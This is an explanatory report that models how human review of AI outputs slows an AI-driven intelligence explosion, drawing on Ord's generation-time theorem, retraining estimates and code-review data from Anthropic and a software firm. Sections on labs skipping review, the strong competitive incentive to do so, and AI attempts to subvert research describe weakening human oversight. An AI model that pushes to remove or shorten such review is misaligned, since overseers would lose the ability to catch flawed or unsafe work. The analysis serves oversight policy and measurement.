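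The model's main conclusion is that better AI reduces the human effort per decision, but twice the work still takes twice the effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* also claims that there is no intermediate case between this proportional relationship and full automation, which it calls its sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong. It makes an exception for work that machines can check, such as code with good tests or mathematics with formal proofs. If machines could check 90% of what people now review, s would fall from 10% to about 1%, and the ceiling at a ρ of −1 would rise from 10 to about 100.

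More reliable AI could do the same gradually. Suppose people want at least an 80% chance that the AI makes no mistake between checks. They would have to check every 22 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and every 223 steps if each is 99.9% reliable, according to a formula in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. Each extra nine of reliability therefore multiplies V by about ten. To keep progress accelerating with r at 1.2, the next nine would have to come before software became 16 times as efficient. With r at 1.9, the limit would be 79 times. This reply could therefore succeed if reviewers are willing to check less often as the AI improves.

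Tadepalli's model, in which the human-only share of research keeps shrinking, gives more support to sustained acceleration. Tadepalli combines METR's time-horizon measurements with data on how long tasks take people, and estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research raises the ceiling on research speed about 11-fold, when twofold would be enough to sustain acceleration. The ceiling rose fast enough in 85% of 200,000 simulations, but only 49% produced an intelligence explosion, mostly because the efficiency of AI labour grew too slowly in the rest.

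The ease of substitution, which corresponds to ρ, explained just 2% of Tadepalli's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. ρ matters far more in the tables above because they hold the human share fixed, while in Tadepalli's model it keeps shrinking. A rule that kept even 1% of research tasks with people would prevent an explosion, as Tadepalli defines one, in all 200,000 simulations. Takeoff could still be extremely fast, even without endless acceleration. At the model's central value of ρ, about −0.64, research effort could rise roughly 130,000-fold before it reached the ceiling.

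### What if labs skip review?

Skipping human review means setting s to zero. The ceiling then disappears, r returns to its original value, and the equations reduce to those of the earlier models. The difference in speed between the two versions is how much review slows progress.

The slowdown from review can be large enough to tempt a lab to skip it. Suppose AI labour has grown 100-fold, s is 10% and ρ is −1. A lab that reviews everything does research 9.2 times as fast as at the start, compared with 100 times for a lab that reviews nothing. Even if 90% of the unchecked results were useless, the second lab would still be slightly ahead, at 10 times its starting speed. With ρ at −0.2, it would be ahead if half of its results were useless.

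This comparison assumes that bad results are merely useless, but later research can build on them. *The Novelty Bottleneck* points out that a chain of 100 steps has a 37% chance of being free of errors if each step is 99% reliable, and a 0.6% chance if each is 95% reliable. A lab that never checked anything might therefore lose much more of its work than the share of results that were wrong to begin with.

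The equations count every unit of research effort as equally good whether or not anyone has checked it, so a training method with a hidden flaw raises A by as much as a sound one. AI reviewers might find some of the flaws, though they may share the blind spots of the AI that did the research. Setting the review term to zero shows how fast a lab could go without human checks, but not whether the resulting AI would be correct or safe.

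## What happens if every generation must wait for a review?

A review that takes at least two weeks slows takeoff even if a lab has more reviewers than it needs. The delay depends on how often the lab has to wait, which depends on how AI progress divides into rounds. Ord concludes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress can reach infinity at a finite date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero fast enough. A fixed-length review in every round would keep progress from reaching infinity at a finite date, but it could still be very fast.

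### Rounds that smooth equations hide

Most takeoff models use differential equations, in which every improvement speeds up research the moment it exists. Ord points out that real feedback loops work in steps. When a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. People often can't hear steps that short, and a smooth equation describes them well enough. But one round of AI improving AI can take months or years.

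Ord therefore uses a difference equation:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Aₙ is the AI's capability after n rounds, and f(Aₙ) is the improvement in the next round. Tₙ is the generation time, which is how long round n takes, and adding up the generation times gives the date.

The two kinds of equation can behave very differently. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1, each round adds A², and each round takes a month. Capability is then 2 after one month, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. The matching differential equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after one month (both calculated for this reference). The results differ because in the differential equation, improvements made in the first hour speed up the second hour's work, whereas in the version with rounds, the AI that was ready at the start of the month does all of that month's work.

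Ord also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. In the example, going from 42 to 1,806 takes one month but includes more than five doublings, so the doubling time has fallen below six days while the generation time is still a month.

### The singularity theorem

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total (the "Zeno condition").
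- The improvements add up to infinity (the "boundlessness condition").

If the generation times have no finite total, only a finite number of generations can finish before any given date. Each generation adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the improvements have a finite total, capability can never exceed a fixed level, however many generations there are. If the generation times have a finite total but the improvements do not, infinitely many generations finish before some date, and capability passes every finite level by then.

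Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so they don't meet the first condition. Larger improvements can't make up for this. In one of Ord's examples, the generation time falls as 1/n and every round multiplies A by 2^A, yet A stays finite at every date. In another, A does reach infinity, even though the generation time falls only slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and each round adds just 1/n to A.

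Any minimum generation time, however short, rules out infinite growth. If each generation takes at least two weeks, at most 26 can finish in a year. A one-minute minimum would also satisfy the theorem, but it would add at most ten minutes to ten generations. Training runs and experiments already take some time, so they rule out infinite growth even without human review. Review matters in practice because it could raise the minimum from hours to weeks.

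Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the growth law with a fixed delay before better AI can help with research, though growth remains extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.39, the *logarithm* of software quality eventually doubles every 6.4 months. Software that had become 100 times better would be 10,000 times better 6.4 months later, and 100 million times better after another 6.4 months. With a two-week delay, the logarithm would double about once a month (calculations made for this report using their formula). Li and colleagues attribute the delay to training and deployment, not to review.

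### Ord's phases, and where review could fit

Ord considers it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, and describes how an explosion might unfold if they reach a minimum:

- **Phase 0:** People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at its human-only rate.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more of the work and shortens each round, so the growth rate itself rises.
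- **Phase 2:** Rounds have reached their minimum length, and capability grows exponentially at a much higher, steady rate.
- **Phase 3:** Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The steady growth in phase 2 depends on each round improving capability by the same proportion. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear.

The sources Ord gives for the minimum time are technical, such as the months needed to design better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and don't include human review. Human control appears only in the introduction, in a list of restrictions that laws, industry practice or company policies might impose, alongside monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses at certain capability levels. Ord then sets these restrictions aside to concentrate on the mathematics. Ord therefore treats review as optional, although a modeller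 could include it in Tₙ without changing the equations.

The restrictions on Ord's list would have different effects. A few enforced pauses would only postpone infinite growth, because the total time to reach it would still be finite. A limit of, say, 50% a month would directly hold growth to an exponential. A review in every round would limit the number of rounds in a year but not the amount of progress in each. A lab could respond by making each new model a bigger improvement on the last, which would probably make the model harder to review.

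### A two-week review in every round

The following example was made for this reference. Machine work, including training, takes three months in the first round and half as long in each later round. Without review, any number of rounds would finish within six months. Suppose instead that people must review each new model for two weeks before it can work on the next one, and that all other work stops during the review.

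| Round | Machine work | Round with review | Total time without review | Total time with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 days | 105 days | 3.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 | 46 days | 60 days | 4.5 months | 5.4 months |
| 3 | 23 days | 37 days | 5.3 months | 6.6 months |
| 4 | 11 days | 25 days | 5.6 months | 7.5 months |
| 5 | 6 days | 20 days | 5.8 months | 8.1 months |
| 10 | 4 hours | 14 days | 6.0 months | 10.6 months |

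A two-week review makes the first round, with its three-month training run, 15% longer. By the fourth round, the review takes up more than half the time, and by the tenth, almost all of it. Later rounds never come faster than every two weeks. In general, a review of length v makes a round with machine work of length W longer by a factor of 1 + v/W, so the same review lengthens rounds by a larger factor as AI gets faster.

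In Ord's terms, phase 1 ends around the fourth or fifth round, when machine work drops below two weeks. Progress after that is still fast. If each round doubled capability, 26 rounds a year would multiply it by about 67 million, unless it reached a ceiling first.

The delay also grows with the length of the review. Ten rounds would take 6.3 months with a one-day review and 16 months with a one-month review.

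Infinite growth becomes possible again if the reviews get shorter quickly enough. If each review took 20% less time than the last, starting from two weeks, all the reviews would take ten weeks in total. All the rounds would then finish within 8.3 months. AI tools might shorten reviews at this rate for a while, but not below the time a person needs to reach a decision.

The incentive to skip review would be strongest in the late rounds. A rival that didn't wait would save only two weeks out of fifteen in the first round, but it could finish the tenth round about 80 times as fast.

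### Training runs and other minimum times

Ord gives three examples of how much generation times vary. The table adds a two-week review to each. The last column was calculated for this report.

| What AI improves | Generation time | Effect of a two-week review |
|---|---|---|
| The technology for printing advanced chips | Decades | Less than 0.2% longer |
| Pretraining | Months | About 15% longer for a three-month round |
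| Scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps | Seconds | Two weeks instead of seconds |

The most important comparison is with training runs that last three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention two possible ways to avoid such long runs, though they consider it unclear how far either can go. Developers could keep improving the same model after its initial training, or use more efficient algorithms to reach a given capability with less training.

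Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much training would slow an explosion. It starts from a rough estimate that software must double five times before software research goes twice as fast. If a lab must also train each new model from scratch, the whole cycle goes twice as fast only when research and training both take half as long. Five doublings halve the research time, and the lab uses a sixth to train an equally capable model in half the time instead of training a better one. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of its pace takes about 20% more software progress. In an extreme scenario where one doubling would have been enough without retraining, the lab needs two.

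Forethought also built simple spreadsheet models that gave much longer delays. In one case, AI capabilities reached infinity about 5 months after the full automation of AI R&D without retraining. With retraining, it took 16 months if the first training run lasted 100 days and 10 months if it lasted 30 days. The 20% estimate is lower because it assumes that labs will already have shortened their training runs by the time AI takes over research. Retraining therefore matters most if automation comes suddenly. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

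In Forethought's models, better algorithms keep making training faster. Elsewhere, Forethought gives the example of a two-month training run and a 30-fold gain in efficiency. A lab could use part of that gain to cut the run to a third of its length and the rest to make the model ten times larger. Better algorithms don't shorten a review of fixed length.

Suppose a full cycle takes 52 weeks, including two for review, and ignore retraining. Halving the cycle to 26 weeks means cutting the other work from 50 weeks to 24, which takes 5.3 doublings of software instead of the 5 needed without review. The next three halvings take 5.6, 6.4 and 9.2 doublings. The cycle then lasts just over three weeks, and no improvement in software can halve it again, because review alone takes two (all calculations for this reference).

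*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* contains a similar limit. Its model has a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. When research is very fast, the rate at which an advantage can grow approaches

ln(R) / τ

R is the strength of the feedback, written earlier as χa/σ. The delay, τ, doesn't affect whether progress amplifies itself, but doubling it halves the maximum rate. Burtsev sets τ at six months, so an extra two-week review would lower the maximum rate by about 7%. If AI had already cut τ to two weeks, the same review would halve the maximum rate (calculations for this reference). In this model, human review can lower χ but isn't part of the delay.

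How short a generation can become is mostly an empirical question. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a 2026 roadmap for recursive self-improvement, also says that sustained acceleration depends partly on how long each generation takes. Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times. These reports would show the effect of review only if they listed time spent waiting for people separately from time spent on training.

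### Reviews that overlap with other work

A review adds to the generation time only if the next round can't proceed without it. If training takes at least 30 days and a 14-day review must follow it, the minimum generation time is 44 days. If reviewers can do all their checking while the model trains, the minimum stays at 30 days.

Most reviews would probably overlap partly with the next round of work. In the example above, the lab stopped work for two weeks in every round. It could instead use the AI it had already approved to start the next round during the review. Each new model does a round in half the time, so two weeks of work by the old model saves the new one a week. In the first three rounds, each review would then delay the lab by about one week instead of two (calculated for this reference).

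Li and colleagues' delayed equation describes a lab of this kind, since research never stops but always relies on AI from some time earlier. The overlap makes progress faster but doesn't make infinite growth possible. Their proof assumes that all of AI's help with research is delayed, so it wouldn't cover a lab that reviewed new models but let AI improve its own tools with no delay. In practice, even those improvements would take at least a few seconds.

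The delay also depends on what the reviewers are deciding. Chan and colleagues note that companies first use their research AI internally. A review before public release therefore adds nothing to the generation time if the new model is already doing research inside the company. A review before internal use does delay the loop, because the new model can't help build its successor until the reviewers approve it.

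### Reviewing each model or each code change

A lab that reviews each new model waits once per generation. Reviewing each code change may mean thousands of waits, but most of them overlap. If 20,000 changes don't depend on one another and each waits two days for approval, a lab with enough reviewers can have them all ready after two days.

The delay depends on the longest chain of changes that must happen in order, rather than the total number of changes. Suppose a researcher needs the result of one approved change before writing the next, and a round contains a chain of 20 such changes. If each waits two days for approval, the round takes at least 40 days, almost three times as long as a two-week review of the finished model (these figures are this reference's own).

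Reviews of individual changes would slow the fastest loops most. An AI agent that can redesign its own scaffold in seconds would have to wait two days before trying the next design. Ord doubts that such loops can get very far on their own, because they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research. Slowing them might therefore reduce progress less than one would expect from the numbers.

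A lab could also avoid most of these waits by having people set the goal and the tests in advance, as in Anthropic's code-speed test. If people then approved only the final result, the chain would wait for them once instead of after every step. But they would have to review one large change containing many steps that nobody had checked separately.

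## What do measurements say about the size of the review term?

Published figures only loosely constrain estimates of how much human review slows AI research. Anthropic reports how much code Claude writes, but not how many hours people spend checking it. The most detailed data on review come from an ordinary software firm.

A modeller needs different data for each part of the review term:

- The review share, s, requires records of working hours from before AI sped up everything else.
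- Review capacity, V, requires counts of how much people check in a month when plenty of work is waiting, and of how that changes as their tools improve.
- Review delay requires timestamps from quiet periods, when no queue adds to the wait.

### Merged code at Anthropic

AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. Anthropic refers to this code as *merged*, meaning added to the company's shared codebase, while "approved" suggests that someone signed off each change. Engineers direct and review Claude's work alongside the automated Claude reviewer, but a merge alone doesn't show how much of the code a person has read.

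The 80% figure helps set the share of coding that AI does, such as f in METR's simpler model, but it is compatible with almost any value of s. It also leaves out rejected code. A lab that merged 80 of every 100 AI-written changes and a lab that merged 80 of every 1,000 could report the same share, although people at the second lab would have ten times as much to check.

Anthropic's figure for code per engineer is more useful. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If people still read every line at the 2024 pace, they now spend eight times as many hours on review, so review took at most an eighth of their time in 2024 (12.5%, calculated for this reference). If it took more, people must now be reading faster or leaving some code unread.

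The upper limit on the review share is much higher with better measures of progress. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% figure is based on a fourfold gain in output, the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. That gain would allow a review share of up to 25%. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which would allow a share of up to 59% (both limits calculated for this reference).

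Staff polls are an unreliable basis for any parameter. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

Anthropic also has evidence that Claude's work needs less correction than before, which would raise V. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. A reviewer who had to check every attempt would now check about 1.3 attempts per success, down from 3.8 (a calculation for this reference). This would nearly triple V if each attempt took as long to check as before. These figures are rough because a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

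A company could easily supply the missing number by reporting how long people spent checking an AI's work. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic doesn't say how long the fixes took to check, but s would be about 2% for this project if checking took a month and about 0.5% if it took a week (calculated for this reference).

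### Work under "high-level" supervision

Chan and colleagues also cite Favaro and Wright at Anthropic, who reported in September 2026 that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work autonomously in August, with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

Chan and colleagues' phrase "high-level supervision" could mean that a person sets the goal and then accepts or rejects the finished result, which counts as human review here. It could also mean that a person monitors the work while AI uses its own results, which doesn't count.

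On either reading, people probably do less checking per unit of work, so V goes up. If, as an extreme case, work under high-level supervision needed no checking and all other work needed as much as before, the share of work that needs checking would have fallen from 99% to 74%, and V would have risen by about a third. Under the same rule, V would be about ten times its original value if the supervised share reached 90%, and about a hundred times if it reached 99% (calculated for this reference). The last few per cent of closely checked work therefore matter far more to a takeoff model than the first 26% of autonomous work.

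### A software firm that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company that makes business software, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other developers can comment on, approve or reject.

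The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use hadn't changed. They conclude that AI raised output by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.1. The range is wide because part of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the researchers can't tell from their data how much of that part came from AI.

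Total volume rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference with lighter human review and AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Only a human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
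| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The 3.1-fold rise is roughly 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.3 (a calculation for this reference). There were 1.5 times as many reviewers, and each reviewed about 1.6 times as many pull requests. The factor of 1.3 comes from letting more pull requests through without human review.

Nearly all the extra reviews per person were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer commented in about three reviews a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that V per reviewer hardly rose for careful checks, even though the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The total number of reviews with comments grew about 1.7-fold, mostly because there were more reviewers. If 39% of pull requests had still received comments, and reviewers had written no more comments than they did, the number of pull requests could have grown only 1.7-fold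 instead of 3.1-fold (calculated for this reference).

However, comments are a crude measure of how carefully someone reviewed a change, since a reviewer can read it closely and find nothing to say. Reviewers might also have written more comments if the company had required them.

The lighter checks had no visible effect on reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and their share did not rise among developers who adopted AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. If that means the company could safely use less human checking, a modeller should raise V. But reverts are a late and incomplete sign of problems. He and colleagues note that they miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code, and that rapid growth in volume dilutes their share.

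The study also found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reviewers' time. AI-written changes may instead be more complex in ways that their size doesn't capture. Either explanation would justify a lower V or a longer delay for AI-written code.

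Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a commented human review took at least 63 hours from first commit to completion. This threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. Times for all pull requests together came back down in 2026, but only because fewer of them went through careful review.

These delays include coding time and time spent in queues, so they are not minimums. Nine in ten carefully reviewed changes were finished within about three days, so the two-day wait per change in the previous section's example is probably longer than typical.

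### Can other organisations' data fill the gaps?

A software firm's pull requests are only a partial guide to AI research, where people also check experiments, results and whole models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares changes in human review with evidence of AI use in leading open-source AI R&D projects up to June 2026. Such data can show whether human review becomes rarer as AI use grows. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review.

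If people in some organisations review AI-written code less often, V is higher for that code. Suppose, using rates invented for this reference, that they review 80% of other changes and 72% of AI-written ones. The same number of reviews then covers about 11% more AI-written changes. That gain would be small compared with the growth in code at Anthropic or at the software firm.

AI help for reviewers could also raise V. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. Between 13% and 23% let AI generate review comments autonomously. These figures show that reviewers use the tools, but they don't measure how much more each reviewer can check as AI improves, which a takeoff model needs as an input.

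Comparing firms that use AI review with firms that don't could easily give the wrong answer. Interviews in the same study suggest that a growing number of pull requests may lead developers to adopt AI review. Firms with AI reviewers would then tend to have longer queues even if the tools worked well.

### Much more code, slightly more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. A shortage of reviewers could produce this gap, because most of the extra code can't reach users if people can approve only slightly more than before.

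Other causes would produce the same gap:

- Testing, design and decisions about what to build may take as long as before.
- Teams may put more changes into each release.
- Developers may record their work in more and smaller steps, which raises coding activity without adding features.
- AI may write code that was never going to have its own release. Anthropic's staff, for example, use Claude for exploratory tools and clean-up work that they wouldn't otherwise have done.

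The two percentages are little help in estimating s. By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as fast, about 64% of the original work was in steps that AI didn't speed up (a calculation for this reference). Review could account for all, some or none of that 64%. The calculation also assumes that coding activity measures speed, which it may not.

Data from He and colleagues suggest that code review may not explain the gap. At their company, the share of pull requests that merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so most of the extra code was still merged. If releases there had risen by just 30%, the hold-up would have come mainly after the merge.

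To show that review was the cause, a researcher would first have to find finished changes waiting for reviewers. A stronger test would add reviewers to some randomly chosen teams. If releases rose only in those teams, review capacity was limiting releases. If the queue shortened but releases stayed the same, something else was limiting them.

### Which company data would settle it?

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, how fast AI is progressing and how much oversight people still exercise. Several would help estimate the review term, but none directly measures how long work waits for a reviewer. The last column gives this reference's assessment.

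| Quantity needed | Closest proposed metric | What companies would record | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours, for s | Researcher time allocation | Share of working time spent reviewing AI outputs | Whether the work had to wait for the review |
| Gains from reviewers' tools, for V | Staff surveys | Self-reported speed-up when reviewing AI outputs | A measured speed-up |
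| Share of work used unchecked, for V | Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Whether people reviewed each sampled output, how, and what defects it had | A common definition of review |
| Which actions require approval | AI permission lists | The level of human approval that each type of action needs | How often staff make exceptions |
| Queue times, for the delay | None | – | Times of submission, first review and decision |

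Reviewer hours are the most useful of these for a takeoff model. Chan, Padarath and their co-authors suggest measuring them with software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, with separate categories for writing code, directing AI and reviewing its outputs. Tracking would work best if it started before AI took over most of the work, because s refers to the original division of time. If AI had already shortened everything except review, the current division would overstate s. Time-tracking also raises privacy concerns, and it doesn't measure how tiring the work is.

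Spending data could provide a cruder upper limit. One proposed metric is the share of R&D spending that goes to compute. Human reviewers' share can't exceed the remainder. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers spent a fifth of their time on review, review would have a weight of about 7% in a formula that included compute (calculated for this reference).

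The retrospectives would be the best source for the share of work used unchecked. Companies would randomly sample pull requests, data analyses and training-run logs, and record whether people had reviewed each one before use, when anyone found a defect, and how serious it was. A modeller could then compare defect rates in reviewed and unreviewed work, which is more informative than a revert rate. The retrospectives are also among the most laborious proposals. AI and people often write an output together, and experts can disagree about whether a scientific analysis is defective.

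Permission lists are easier to compile, but they show policy rather than practice. A company could require human approval for every change to production code while its staff approve each one in seconds. Someone reading the list would infer a low V, even though review was hardly slowing anything down.

Queue times for code review would take little extra work to collect, because version-control systems already store them. He and colleagues split the time each pull request took into coding, waiting for the first human review, and the period from that review to the final decision. An AI lab could publish the same breakdown for busy and quiet periods, which would help a modeller distinguish a shortage of reviewers from a fixed delay.

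Reviews of whole models need a different record. Another proposed metric is a survey of AI's role in high-stakes decisions, which companies could build into existing approvals such as training-run sign-offs. If companies also recorded when each approval was requested and decided, they could measure how much time review adds to each model generation.

Companies have begun to publish some of these data. According to *Comprehension Audits*, Anthropic has reported on productivity, AI's role in development, and the company's ability to oversee AI agents and intervene in their work. OpenAI has reported how often AI succeeds at research tasks and how often people have to intervene, by estimated task length. The intervention rate comes closest to measuring checking per unit of work, but it counts interventions rather than the hours people spend checking.

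Government reporting might not fill the gap either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* recommends four metrics as promising for confidential reporting to governments: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, compute use, and compute's share of spending. Time allocation, retrospectives and permission lists are not among them.

A rule could also set the delay in advance. *Comprehension Audits* mentions a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory lag before a company may use a new model for AI R&D. If such a rule were in force, a modeller could take the minimum delay from the text of the rule.
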